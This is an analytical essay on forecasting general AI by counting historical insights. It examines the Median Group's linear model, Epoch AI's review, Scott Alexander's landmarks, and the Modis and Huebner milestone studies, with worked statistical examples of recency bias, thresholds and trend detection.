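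Long delays in recognition are the exception. Most well-cited papers get most of their credit within three to five years, according to *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016). *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) cites earlier work which found that a rarely cited paper's chance of gaining attention falls rapidly the longer it is neglected. But a list of AI insights since 1850 may have only a few dozen entries, so a handful of "sleeping beauties", papers recognized only after a long delay, can change the slope of the count. These papers may also come from outside AI. For about 80 percent of the 1,000 most extreme sleeping beauties, at least three quarters of the citations came from disciplines other than the paper's own.

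### Recency bias

*Recency bias* is error in a list of insights that arises because the importance of recent work is not yet settled. It can make the count for the latest years too high, because people notice the methods they use every day and can't yet tell which ones will last. It can also make the count too low, because a paper that hardly anyone has read may already contain an insight as important as the LSTM.

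Suppose a field produces one important insight every year, but a quarter of them take 20 years to gain recognition. A list compiled today will show 0.75 insights a year for the last two decades and one a year before that, which looks like a slowdown. If the compiler also includes one fashionable idea every two years that later historians will drop, the recent rate becomes 1.25 a year, which looks like an acceleration even though the field's output is the same.

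Ho and Prieto-Gutierrez found that the number of highly cited AI articles in their data, which end in 2022, peaked at 188 for papers from 2019. They take this early peak as a sign of how active the field is. Growth in the field probably raised the numbers, but papers from 2021 and 2022 had also had very little time to reach 100 citations.

It would be fairer to judge every insight at the same age, for example by how experts and textbooks treated it ten years after publication. This might exclude LSTM, but it would exclude slowly recognized insights from every period equally. However, a list compiled in 2026 would have to end in 2016, before the transformer.

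### How the threshold changes the trend

Even with perfect ratings, researchers would still have to decide how significant an insight must be to count. In a hypothetical field where major insights arrive at a constant rate while the number of minor ones doubles every decade, progress would look linear only if the minor ones were excluded.

| Decade | Major insights | Minor insights | All insights |
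|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Second | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| Third | 2 | 40 | 42 |
| Fourth | 2 | 80 | 82 |

The cumulative count rises in a straight line (2, 4, 6, 8) with a high threshold for significance, but curves sharply upward (12, 34, 76, 158) with a low one. Both counts describe the same field correctly. This could plausibly happen in a growing field if the extra researchers mostly refine existing methods.

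Researchers can avoid choosing a threshold by counting every insight and giving major ones more weight, but the trend then depends on the weights. If a major insight counts as ten minor ones, the decades score 30, 40, 60 and 100, so output rises a little more than threefold. If it counts as a hundred, they score 210, 220, 240 and 280, so output rises by only a third.

A high threshold is also more vulnerable to rating errors than it looks. Suppose raters correctly identify every major insight but mistake 5 percent of the minor ones for major. The number of apparently major insights per decade becomes 2.5, 3, 4 and 6, more than doubling only because there are more minor insights to misjudge.

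## The Median Group's list and its linear forecast

In 2018, the Median Group published a list of major technical insights in the history of AI, recording who discovered each one. It also published an interactive model that used the list to make a forecast. Users guessed what share of AI's discoveries people had already made, and the model calculated how long the rest would take. The group's definition of an insight comes from a later revision of the model.

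People who recommended the list described it in two ways. An answer in the forum thread *What were the biggest discoveries innovations in AI and ML* calls it an attempt to list every conceptual breakthrough in AI above a certain significance. *More Insight Timelines* calls it a timeline of the insights that current AI required. These descriptions could produce quite different lists. Expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists, were a major advance in the 1970s, but a modern language model doesn't need them. A forecast of general AI should in principle count only the insights that general AI needs.

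### From a list to a date

Epoch AI summarised the model in a review of ten AI forecasts, with figures from about 2022. The method has four steps:

1. Keep the discoveries that seem at least as significant as LSTM.
2. Fit a straight line to the cumulative count since 1945. Its slope, r_d, is the number of new insights a year.
3. Put a probability distribution on f, the share of the necessary insights that people have already found.
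4. Convert each value of f into a waiting time, and read off the probability that general AI arrives by any given year.

The conversion in the last step is short. If people have found N insights and these make up a share f of the total, the total is N/f. The number still missing is N/f − N, and dividing by the yearly rate gives the wait:

years left = N(1 − f) / (f · r_d)

Suppose a hypothetical list has 120 insights (N = 120) and grows by two a year (r_d = 2). If the list contains 80% of the total (f = 0.8), the total is 150, so 30 insights are missing and finding them would take 15 years. If f is 0.4, the total is 300, so 180 are missing and finding them would take 90 years.

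The formula also equals N/r_d multiplied by (1 − f)/f. Only the first factor comes from the list. It is the time it would take to produce the whole list at the fitted rate, which here is 60 years. The second factor depends only on the guess about f.

| Share already found (f) | Insights still missing | Years left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 13 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 15 |
| 0.6 | 80 | 40 |
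| 0.4 | 180 | 90 |
| 0.2 | 480 | 240 |
| 0.1 | 1,080 | 540 |

Because only the ratio of N to r_d matters, some flaws in the list don't affect the result. Suppose a third of the 120 entries are dead ends that general AI doesn't need, spread evenly over time. Removing them cuts N to 80 and r_d to 1.33, so the ratio is still 60 years.

Old entries are more of a problem. The line starts in 1945, so an entry from Han-dynasty China raises N without affecting the slope. Suppose 20 of the 120 entries predate 1850 and the compiler drops them. If f stays at 0.8, the total falls to 125, the number missing to 25 and the wait to 12.5 years, even though the state of AI hasn't changed. Few people guessing at f would think to lower it from 0.8 (120 of 150 insights) to 0.77 (100 of 130), which would keep the forecast at 15 years.

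The real ratio can be estimated roughly without the entries. If the count rose in a straight line from 1945 to 2018, those years alone contributed 73 years' worth of insights at that rate. The list also has older entries, so N/r_d was more than 73 years in 2018. Anyone who thought half the necessary insights were still missing would therefore have forecast a date after 2091.

### What the fitted line leaves out

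A fitted line gives the average rate over the whole period, which can be far from the current rate. The usual method, least squares, finds the line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical gaps between it and the data. The table shows the results for the three invented curves introduced at the start, which all reach 100 insights in 100 years.

| | Straight line | Upward curve | Flattening curve |
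|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the fitted line, in insights a year | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Actual rate over the last 20 years | 1.0 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Wait for 20 more insights, from the fitted line | 20 years | 21 years | 20 years |

The fitted slopes are almost identical, so the model would give nearly the same forecast for a field that is speeding up and one that is slowing down. At their latest rates, the first needs 8 years and the second needs 67. A user would have to check the shape of the curve with a separate statistical test before trusting the slope.

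### The Pareto option

Users who didn't want to specify their own distribution for f could choose a Pareto distribution. Statisticians use it for quantities such as wealth, where very large values are rare but still common enough to matter. Here it describes the total number of insights that general AI needs. The chance that this total is at most k times the number already found is:

1 − k^(−α)

The parameter α sets how quickly large totals become unlikely. With α = 1, the total has a 50 percent chance of being at most twice N and a 90 percent chance of being at most ten times N. In the invented example, a total of twice N leaves 120 insights to find, so the median wait is 60 years. A total of ten times N leaves 1,080, so the 90th percentile is 540 years.

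| α | 10% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 years | 25 years | 130 years |
| 1 | 7 years | 60 years | 540 years |
| 0.5 | 14 years | 180 years | 5,940 years |

The tail is long because the probability of a large total falls slowly. With α = 1, the total has a 1 percent chance of exceeding 100 times N and a 0.1 percent chance of exceeding 1,000 times N. At a constant rate of discovery, a total of 100 times N means a wait of 5,940 years. The average wait is infinite because each tenfold range of totals (1 to 10 times N, 10 to 100 times N, and so on) adds the same amount to the average, and there are infinitely many ranges.

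The forecast wait also grows as time passes without general AI. Suppose 60 years go by, researchers find another 120 insights, and general AI still hasn't arrived. With α = 1, the median total is again twice the number found, so with 240 found it is now 480, and the median wait has grown from 60 years to 120. This is reasonable for someone whose only evidence is that general AI hasn't been built yet, but the forecast doesn't depend on how capable machines have become in the meantime.

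Laplace's rule of succession, a much simpler calculation, gives almost the same answer. It estimates the chance of success from a record of past trials. After n failures and no successes, the estimated chance of m more failures in a row is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). If each year without general AI is one failed trial, then after 60 such years the chance of another 60 is 61/121, or 50.4 percent. The Pareto option with α = 1 gives exactly 50 percent, so a carefully researched list of insights may add little to a count of the years without general AI.

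### Epoch AI's assessment

Epoch AI divided the ten forecasts into five based on explicit models and five based on people's judgment. The table shows the five models. Their definitions of advanced AI differ, and Epoch AI filled some gaps by fitting smooth curves, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

| Model | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median year | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
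| Biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | 20% | After 2100 | 0.28 |
| Phase transitions | 3% | 8% | 21% | After 2100 | 0.16 |
| Median Group's insights | 4% | 8% | 15% | After 3000 | 0.03 |
| Whole brain emulation | 1% | 25% | 88% | 2064 | 0.03 |

Biological anchors, by Ajeya Cotra, estimates when developers could afford as much computation as nature needed to produce intelligence. Semi-informative priors, by Tom Davidson, extends Laplace's rule. Phase transitions uses the spacing of past economic revolutions. Whole brain emulation estimates when a computer could simulate a human brain in detail.

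The insights model gives the lowest chance of general AI by 2100. It reaches 10 percent only in 2060, and both its median and its 90 percent point lie beyond the year 3000. Those figures reflect the assumed distribution more than the history of AI. A Pareto curve that starts in 2018 with N/r_d = 80 years and α = 0.25 comes close to them, with about 3 percent by 2030, 8 percent by 2050 and 16 percent by 2100, and a median around the year 3200. Other settings fit about as well, so the fit doesn't identify the ones Epoch AI used, but all the settings that fit are very pessimistic. With α = 0.25, there is an even chance that general AI needs more than 16 times as many insights as people have found, and an 18 percent chance that it needs more than 1,000 times as many.

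Epoch AI suggests that the long waits in models of this kind correspond to futures where general AI needs "several as-yet-unforeseen breakthroughs". In the insights model, long waits require far more than several. At two insights a year, a wait from 2018 to the year 3000 means nearly 2,000 more insights, each as significant as LSTM.

The weights measure how much Epoch AI's staff trusted each model relative to the others. Eight people estimated how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially right, and Epoch AI scaled the answers to add up to one. The insights model averaged about 0.03. Two people gave it zero, four gave it 0.01 or 0.02, and the other two gave it 0.07 and 0.15, which made up almost four fifths of its total. Epoch AI warns against reading these numbers too literally. They have little practical effect here, since the insights model contributes only about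 a quarter of a percentage point to the combined forecast for 2050.

Epoch AI doesn't explain the low weight, but it calls linearity the model's key assumption and gives reasons why progress could be faster or slower than linear. Staff generally preferred models that use detailed evidence about AI, such as the cost of computation. But two other models based on broad historical patterns, semi-informative priors and phase transitions, scored much higher than the insights model while giving similar probabilities. Staff therefore probably doubted the insights model's method more than its forecast.

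### Whether general AI needs more insights

The formula gives a positive wait only if some insights are missing. The forum user who shared the revised model in *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model* agreed that general AI would need new theoretical breakthroughs. Someone who thinks existing methods would work with enough computation and data should set f to 1, which makes the wait zero. That can't be right, because building larger systems takes time. The formula has no term for engineering, even though backpropagation and LSTM both took decades to become widely useful.

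The Pareto option gives no probability to the possibility that the list is already complete. A fairer forecast would give it some. If someone puts a 30 percent chance on existing methods being enough within 60 years, and uses the Pareto option with α = 1 for the remaining 70 percent, the chance of general AI within 60 years in the invented example rises from 50 percent to 65 percent. Estimating the arrival date in the 30 percent case would require another kind of model, such as one based on the cost of computation.

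### Separating insights from computing power

The Median Group separated insights from computing power because both make machines more capable, and it wanted to isolate what it called true technological advancement. It described computing power as "an expensive, finite resource" and argued that carefully allocating more of it would not be enough to keep AI improving. The separation is reasonable for keeping records, because otherwise the slope of the list would partly measure spending on computing.

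Separating insights from computation works less well in a forecast, because each can partly replace the other. Suppose 30 insights are missing and researchers find two a year, while growing computing power makes one more unnecessary each year. The gap closes at three a year, so the wait is 10 years instead of 15. In the Median Group's formula, the required number of insights stays fixed however much computation becomes available. The group did consider progress through computation separately in 2018, when it published a rough estimate of whether deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error, could produce general AI.

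Some of the most valuable ideas are ways to make good use of more resources. *Two kinds of test-time scaling* (Tillman, 2026) discusses methods that improve a model's answers by using more computation when it responds. Most of them have the model write out long reasoning, which it learns by training on problems whose answers a computer can check. Tillman thinks these methods have probably sped up the recent growth of AI capabilities. Under a strict reading of the Median Group's definition, they might not count as an insight, because the extra capability comes with extra computation. A looser reading would count them, because earlier models couldn't have used the extra computation nearly as well. The looser reading seems better, but it makes the boundary between insights and resources a matter of judgment.

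People who list AI breakthroughs informally often don't separate insights from advances in hardware. In *What were the biggest discoveries innovations in AI and ML*, one answer credits the current boom mainly to the efficient backward method behind backpropagation and the use of graphics chips for computing, which raised the amount of computation that researchers could afford.

### Interchangeable insights and a constant rate

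That answer also casts doubt on counting every insight equally. If two developments produced most of the progress, finding 100 lesser ones might bring general AI no closer. *More Insight Timelines* proposed a list of insights in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend) that would include judgments of relative importance. Such weights would help to describe the past, but they wouldn't fix the forecast, because no one can judge the importance of future insights in advance.

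General AI may also have to wait for one particularly hard insight. In the invented example, 30 missing insights take 15 years. If 29 of them arrive on schedule but the last takes 50 years, the real wait is 50 years. The whole brain emulation model in Epoch AI's review handles this better by estimating separately when computers, funding, brain scanning and neuroscience will be ready, then using the latest date. That requires knowing what the missing parts are, and a forecast of future insights doesn't have that information.

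Treating insights as interchangeable also fits badly with a constant rate. If the 30 missing insights are equally easy to find and researchers start out finding two a year, each insight has about a 1 in 15 chance of being found in any year. When only 15 are left, the rate is down to one a year, and the last one takes 15 years on average. The expected time to find all 30 is 15 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/30), or about 60 years, four times what the formula gives. Keeping the rate at two a year would take steadily more effort as the remaining insights became scarcer.

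A changing rate would transform the long tail. The table uses the invented example with α = 1.

| Rate of discovery | Median wait | 90% point |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2 a year | 60 years | 540 years |
| Starts at 2 a year and doubles every 20 years | 32 years | 86 years |
| Starts at 2 a year and halves every 20 years | Never | Never |

In the last row, researchers find only 58 more insights however long they continue, with about a one-in-three chance that this is enough. Epoch AI points out that the linear forecast would be too optimistic if researchers have been finding the easiest insights first, and too pessimistic if more research investment speeds up discovery. The three rows differ so much that the assumption of a constant rate affects the long-term forecast more than any plausible correction to the list would.

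### Guessing the share already found

The forecast depends even more on f, which can't be determined from the list because a count of the insights people have found doesn't directly measure how many are missing. In the invented example, lowering f from 0.8 to 0.4 multiplies the wait by six, while a 20 percent error in r_d changes it by about a fifth.

A forecaster can also easily work backward from a date to a share. Someone who already expects general AI in 20 years can choose f = 60/(60 + 20), or 0.75, and the model will give that date. This isn't dishonest, but the output is then not independent evidence about the date.

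The Median Group was right to let users enter a whole distribution for f, because a single best guess makes the expected wait look too short. Suppose a user thinks that 0.8 and 0.4 are equally likely. The average of these values, 0.6, gives a wait of 40 years, but the average of the two waits is 52.5 years.

The list can at least reveal old guesses that were too high. Suppose an expert said, when the field had 60 insights, that it had 80 percent of what general AI needed, which implies a total of 75. If the count later reaches 120 and general AI still hasn't arrived, then under the model's assumptions the true share at the time was below 50 percent. A record of such guesses from each decade would show whether experts tend to overestimate this share, and by how much.

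### Comparison with forecasts in 2026

When Epoch AI wrote its review, the five judgment-based forecasts were already far more optimistic than the insights model, with medians between 2039 and 2060. More recent forecasts vary widely, but the insights model is still at the late end of the range. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) cites survey medians of 2047 or 2116, and forecasting markets that put the chance of general AI by 2030 at 50 percent. The insights model puts that chance at 4 percent.

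Prominent forecasters now tend to start from how much AI systems can already do. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* estimates when AI will reach milestones such as automating all coding. It puts full coding automation three to five years later than its authors' previous model did, largely because they now expect less help from AI before then.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a simpler method with three parameters. It starts from the coding uplift, which is how many times faster work goes with AI assistance, and assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. An uplift of 2 would become 3 after one doubling, 5 after two and 9 after three. One of the forecasters estimates the present uplift at 2, with a lower bound of about 1.04, based on a study by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities.

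That starting point is very uncertain too, but the uncertainty affects the forecast much less. If the true uplift is 1.04 instead of 2, the excess over 1, which is the part that grows, is 25 times smaller, and growth makes up the difference in fewer than five doublings. In the Median Group's formula, 25 times as many missing insights makes the wait 25 times as long. This advantage depends on growth staying exponential, which is as much an assumption as the Median Group's straight line. But researchers can measure the uplift now and check it again next year, which nobody can do with the share of insights still missing.

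## Whether the lists show a steady, rising or falling rate

The Median Group's forecast depends on a constant rate of discovery. A straight line usually fits a cumulative count of insights well, but this is weak evidence of a constant rate, because the same is true of almost any cumulative count.

### Why a good fit proves little

The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the data that the line accounts for. It ranges from 0, for a line that does no better than the average, to 1, for a perfect fit. Suppose N(t) grows as t², so the rate of discovery rises steadily from zero and the field finds three times as many insights in the second half of the period as in the first. If time runs from 0 to 1, the best straight line is t − 1/6. The variance of t² is 4/45 and the variance of the line is 1/12, so R² is 15/16, or about 0.94. The table adds a gentler curve and two of the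 invented curves from the start.

| Cumulative count | What happens to the rate | R² of a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Grows as t² | Rises steadily from zero | 0.94 |
| Grows as t to the power 1.5 | Rises from zero, but more and more slowly | 0.98 |
| Invented upward curve | Rises twelvefold | 0.85 |
| Invented flattening curve | Falls to a sixth | 0.93 |

The fits are good because the line rises and a cumulative count can never fall. The points aren't independent either. If one decade produces five more insights than expected, every later point is five higher too. Standard regression software assumes independent errors, so its margin of error for the slope is far too small. With 70 yearly points and a truly constant average rate, it would be about ten times too small.

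### Counting by decade

A better method is to count the new insights in each decade separately, then check whether the counts differ by more than chance would produce. The natural comparison is a *Poisson process*, in which events happen independently at a constant average rate. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its average, so if a field averages 10 insights a decade, the standard deviation is about 3.2. Decades with 7 and 13 insights would both be unremarkable, and about 96 percent of decades would have between 4 and 16.

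This much noise easily hides a modest trend. If the rate starts at 10 a decade and grows 1 percent a year, the expected counts in seven successive decades are about 10, 11, 12, 13, 15, 16 and 18. They add up to 96, or nearly 14 a decade, and all seven are within about 1.2 standard deviations of that average.

A sharper test uses the average date of the insights, which should be close to the middle of the period if the rate is constant. For n insights over T years, the average varies by chance with a standard deviation of T/√(12n), which is 2.1 years for 96 insights over 70 years. Growth of 1 percent a year would move the average 4.0 years past the middle. That is just under two standard deviations, so a compiler using the usual 5 percent significance threshold would miss the growth about half the time.

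The next table gives the number of insights needed for a four-in-five chance of detecting steady growth with this test. The first period starts roughly when AI became a field, and the second starts with Boole's work.

| Growth in the rate per year | Insights needed over 70 years | Insights needed over 175 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 770 | 125 |
| 1% | 200 | 33 |
| 2% | 51 | 10 |

A longer period makes a trend much easier to detect because growth has more time to build up. At 1 percent a year, the rate doubles in 70 years but rises almost sixfold in 175. The same numbers apply to a rate that falls by the same factor. A list with a few dozen entries since 1950 is therefore too short to distinguish a constant rate from one that has doubled or halved.

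The average date on the eight-item list is 1964, 26 years after the middle of the period from 1850 to 2026. But if insights came at a steady rate, the average of eight dates would have a standard deviation of 18 years, so the gap could well be chance.

These numbers are also optimistic, because they depend on insights arriving independently. Lu and colleagues found that new ideas in computer science come in bursts. If insights always arrived in pairs, a list would need twice as many entries for the same chance of success. A larger list also reduces only random error. If the compiler split recent work into finer entries, or misjudged its importance because of recency bias, a thousand entries would make the wrong trend look more certain.

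### Six landmarks on the way to language models

Short lists are still popular because they tell a clear story. Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, names six landmarks on the road to today's large language models (LLMs):

| Date | Landmark | Years since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | Neural networks | |
| 1967 | Multi-layer perceptron | About 10 |
| 2010 | Modern deep learning | 43 |
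| 2017 | Transformer and LLM | 7 |
| 2022 | Chatbots and RLHF, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer | 5 |
| 2024 | Chain of thought and test-time compute, as in reasoning models | 2 |

The apparent acceleration in the last four gaps, which shrink from 43 years to 2, could be due to chance. If the list starts with the perceptron in 1957 and the later landmarks arrived at random, dates at least this lopsided would come up about 6 percent of the time. The list also omits backpropagation and LSTM. Adding them makes the gaps from 1967 onward 19, 11, 13, 7, 5 and 2 years, and raises that probability to 12 percent.

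The dates are debatable. Alexander places RLHF in 2022, when ChatGPT made it famous, but researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the technique in 2017. With the 2017 date, the landmarks since 2010 are 7, 0 and 7 years apart, which shows no acceleration.

Alexander uses the landmarks to answer an argument, not to measure a rate. The argument is that LLMs can never become general AI, which needs a "new paradigm" and must therefore be far away. He replies that this depends on how new the paradigm has to be. He treats the landmarks as a family tree and asks which ancestor general AI would share with LLMs. He thinks general AI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning. Two well-known sceptics, Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, usually say the field went wrong with LLMs. By Alexander's account, LeCun thinks the first general AI may still use deep learning,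 while Marcus expects it to combine ideas from deep learning with something else.

To estimate the wait, Alexander uses *Lindy's law*, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. The transformer arrived nine years ago, so an equally revolutionary advance should take about nine more. For an advance as large as deep learning, the figure is 16 years. The chance of still waiting after w more years, when T years have already passed, is:

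T / (T + w)

This gives a 25 percent chance of a new advance within T/3 years, which is three years for one like the transformer and about five for one like deep learning. Alexander points out that this is roughly when people who think LLMs are enough expect general AI anyway. The formula is the same as the Median Group's Pareto option with α = 1, but uses years instead of insights. Alexander reaches a much earlier date because he starts counting in 2010 or 2017 and assumes one more advance is enough.

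Both choices are open to objection. If general AI needs two advances as large as the transformer, the same reasoning gives a 25 percent chance of reaching it within nine years instead of three, and a 50 percent chance within 22 years instead of nine. Counting from the latest advance also leaves out how rare such advances have been. If neural networks and deep learning are the only two advances of their size in about 70 years, a constant rate gives a 13 percent chance of another within five years, about half of Alexander's figure.

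As with the Pareto option, the predicted wait grows with each passing year. That is hard to justify for someone who can estimate the rate from a list of earlier advances.

Alexander considers Lindy's law too pessimistic. He argues that new ideas get harder to find, but growth in the number of researchers usually offsets this, so the time between advances stays roughly constant. He adds that AI's workforce has grown unusually fast. His own list doesn't show roughly constant gaps, though six landmarks are too few to rule out that pattern.

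He also expects little delay between discovering a new paradigm and using it. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but he attributes most of that time to building larger systems, which companies now have. If LLMs stopped improving, he thinks the leading companies would try the alternatives they already know about and within months find one that works. This is more speculative, because it assumes the missing idea already exists in some form, and a list of past successes doesn't show how often such a search fails.

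### A timeline with 529 entries

A much longer list removes most of the noise, but it is less clear what its entries have in common. Globaïa's *Artificial Intelligence Timeline* had 529 entries in April 2026, from tic-tac-toe in 1300 BC to milestones that haven't happened yet. Only 24 predate 1850, and the entries clearly become denser over time.

But few of those 24 are insights. Six are myths or fiction, including *Frankenstein* and the bronze giant Talos, who guarded Crete. Seven are self-operating devices, such as a mechanical duck that appeared to digest grain. One entry, the Mechanical Turk, was a chess-playing machine with a person hidden inside. Globaïa files only three under logic and mathematics: Aristotle's *Organon*, Ramon Llull's rotating disks for combining concepts, and Leibniz's plan for a language in which people could settle disputes by calculation.

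Globaïa's timeline is long enough to detect a small change in the rate of entries. But such a change would be very weak evidence of a change in the rate of insights, because the timeline draws partly on Epoch AI's data, which covers the years after 2010 far better than earlier ones.

### Milestones since the big bang

The physicist and futurologist Theodore Modis tried to avoid this problem by using only milestones of equal importance. He collected thirteen sets of turning points between the big bang and the present from various scientific sources, and used the spacing between them to measure the growth of complexity (*Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis, 2002). The milestones get closer together toward the present. The inventor Ray Kurzweil reads this kind of pattern as exponential growth that leads to a *singularity*, a point at which change becomes too fast to predict.

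Modis fitted both an exponential curve and a *logistic* curve, which is S-shaped and grows fastest at its midpoint. He preferred the logistic, citing the quality of the fit and common sense, and concluded that the rate of change had already peaked. *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity* puts that peak at around 1990.

*Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* points out that the same series can be read as the first half of a logistic curve or as the approach to a singularity. The two curves are nearly identical early on. A logistic curve is only 3 percent below the matching exponential at five doubling times before its midpoint, a third below it at one doubling time before, and half below it at the midpoint. The choice between Kurzweil's reading and Modis's therefore depends on the last few milestones, whose importance is hardest to judge.

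About twenty years after the original forecast, Modis published an update. The exponential curve had predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he saw none. The logistic curve put the next one around 2033, possibly a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics and other fields. But *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) uses a series of milestones that runs from fire to AI. If AI is now a milestone, the accuracy of the exponential forecast depends heavily on which date marks it. The transformer (2017) came within a year of the predicted 2018 milestone, while AlexNet (2012) and ChatGPT (2022) are three and four years from the nearest predicted date. Modis still finds that the series fits a logistic pattern, and thinks a slowdown may begin soon.

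The strongest reason to doubt the acceleration is that people list recent events in finer detail. Suppose one important event happens every year, and the chance that a list includes it is ten divided by its age in years. The list will have about 23 events from 10 to 100 years ago, 23 from 100 to 1,000 years ago, and 23 from 1,000 to 10,000 years ago. The listed rate rises tenfold at each step towards the present, although the true rate is constant. Alexander's last four landmarks have a similar pattern. In 2026 they are 16, 9, 4 and 2 years old, so each is about half the age of the one before.

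Old lists could help distinguish real acceleration from the effect of fading memory. If fading memory explains the apparent acceleration, a list compiled in 1900 should show the rate rising steeply towards 1900, and one compiled in 1960 should show it rising steeply towards 1960. If the acceleration is real, lists from different years should agree about when it happened. Combining thirteen sources, as Modis did, doesn't provide this check unless the sources were compiled at widely different times.

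### Innovations per head

In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), the physicist Jonathan Huebner argued that innovation had been in decline for more than a century. He took 7,198 events since 1453 from *The History of Science and Technology* by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans. He divided the number of events in each year by the world's population and fitted a modified bell curve, which peaks in 1873. From the area under the curve, he estimated that humanity had already reached 85 percent of the technology that would ever be economically feasible.

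The decline depends on dividing by population. Huebner's fitted curve gives about 16 events a year per billion people in 1873, or roughly 22 a year for a population of about 1.4 billion. *Entering a dark age of innovation* (Adler 2005) gives the rate at the time of the study as seven per billion, or a little over 40 a year for 6 billion people. So the number of innovations per year nearly doubled while the number per head more than halved. Huebner acknowledged that there were more innovations in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth. His curve was due to fall to three events a year per billion people in 2024, matching the highest level of the Dark Ages. With 8 billion people, that would be 24 a year, slightly more than in 1873.

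World population is a crude measure of how many people are trying to innovate. *Discussion of Huebner Article* (Modis, 2005) raises the point that innovators are a shrinking share of humanity, which would make the decline per innovator gentler than the decline per head. Huebner thought that dividing by population, if anything, understated the decline. World output per head grew 9.6-fold during the twentieth century while population grew 3.8-fold, so dividing by output per head instead of population would make the decline about 2.5 times as steep.

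He also pointed out that the book splits recent events into more entries than earlier ones. It has 37 separate entries for space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003, most of which he considered minor improvements on the first. Merging those entries would lower the recent rate further, which weakens the case for acceleration and strengthens Huebner's. The effect is small, since the shuttle entries come to 1.6 a year, or about 4 percent of the total.

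As a check on the list, Huebner looked at patents granted to US residents per head of population. *Creative Accounting* (Bailey 2005) reports that they peaked around 1915, fell by half by 1985, and recovered to 75 percent of the peak by 1999. John Smart, who headed a think tank on accelerating change, extended the data and found that the figure was back to 95 percent. This badly weakens patents as evidence of a lasting decline. They were never a very good measure over such a long period, because patent laws changed a lot, as the Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* notes.

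Smart's main reply was that innovation has become harder to see. Adler reports that Smart accepted Huebner's findings but argued that more and more progress happens "under the hood". Designing and manufacturing a modern car, for example, takes a huge amount of computation that nobody lists as an invention. In a passage that appears in stbalbach's forum thread *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), Smart added that people who already have good housing and transport want innovations in things like entertainment and social status, which are harder to count.

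Huebner answered that an innovation is probably minor if historians of technology don't notice it. This inference is too hasty, since by that standard LSTM was still minor in 2005. But Smart's argument is also hard to test, because anyone can explain away a decline by appealing to unlisted innovations.

Kurzweil objected that Huebner's list was arbitrary. Huebner had already argued that a subjective list is still useful if the compiler applies the same criteria throughout. His list has some support from a 2012 comparison by Woodley, cited by the Adam Smith Institute, which found a correlation of 0.865 between Huebner's numbers and those in Murray's *Human Accomplishment*. But the two lists could agree partly because historians read one another and share blind spots. Kurzweil's objection also applies to milestone lists that show acceleration. Eric Drexler, who developed some of the key ideas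 behind nanotechnology, suggested tracking capabilities directly, such as the speed of transport or the cost of computation.

### Papers per hour

In 2020, Tang and colleagues proposed a measure of AI's "innovation speed" that involves no judgment of importance. They calculated the average time between consecutive AI preprint submissions to arXiv in a given year, then took the inverse. In 2019 the average was 0.262 hours, which gives a speed of 3.817 preprints an hour.

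Despite its precise timestamps, the innovation speed is just a count of papers. The gaps between papers in a year add up to the time from the first paper to the last, so the speed is the number of papers, minus one, divided by about a year. For 2019 that is 33,395 divided by roughly 8,750 hours, or 3.817 papers per hour.

Tang and colleagues also looked separately at high-impact papers, and found that the average gap between them fell from about 67 days in 1994 to less than 10 hours from 2015 onwards. But this category is much broader than a list of insights. They defined high-impact as the most cited 20 percent of all the preprints in their data, or about 23,000 papers, while few if any lists of insights have even a thousand entries.

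They also used two other measures of activity. One was the rate at which new researchers enter the field, which reached 5.26 an hour in 2019. They treated the other, how often authors post new versions of their papers, as a sign of trial and error, but uploading a paper again to correct a typo also raises that figure. In the same data, the number of AI preprints grew roughly tenfold every six years. If significant insights had grown at that pace, a field with one a year in 1995 would have had 10,000 a year by 2019.

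## Why growing research effort can yield a steady count

A constant rate of discovery looks odd in a growing field because it means that each insight takes more effort than before. If research effort doubles every eight years, roughly the pace of AI papers, each insight takes 32 times as much effort after 40 years. In *Moral issues relating to the economics of new knowledge*, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher (1982) asked whether a fixed amount of effort keeps yielding equally significant results as science progresses, and a steady count despite growing effort implies that it doesn't.

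A steady count also seems to require a coincidence, because the research effort needed per insight has to grow exactly as fast as total effort. Several theories explain why the two rates might match.

### Rescher's law

Rescher had proposed an answer in *Scientific Progress* (1978). Under his law of logarithmic returns, the number of first-rate discoveries grows with the logarithm of total effort:

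N = K log E

N is the cumulative count, E is all the effort since the field began, K is a constant, and logarithms are natural. Each doubling of E adds the same number of discoveries, about 0.69 × K, whether from 10 to 20 researcher-years or from one million to two million.

The straight line follows in one step. If effort grows exponentially at a rate n, then E grows in proportion to e^(nt), where t is time. The logarithm of e^(nt) is nt, so:

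N = Knt + a constant

If K = 40 and total effort E grows by n = 5 percent a year, the field finds two insights a year. Effort doubles every 14 years, and each doubling adds 28 insights. The rate of discovery stays steady because the effort needed for the next insight, about E/K, grows at the same rate as E.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who has studied how to prioritise research, explains that Rescher inferred this logarithmic law from the observation that first-rate discoveries had accumulated linearly while resources grew exponentially. So the law isn't independent evidence that discoveries accumulate linearly.

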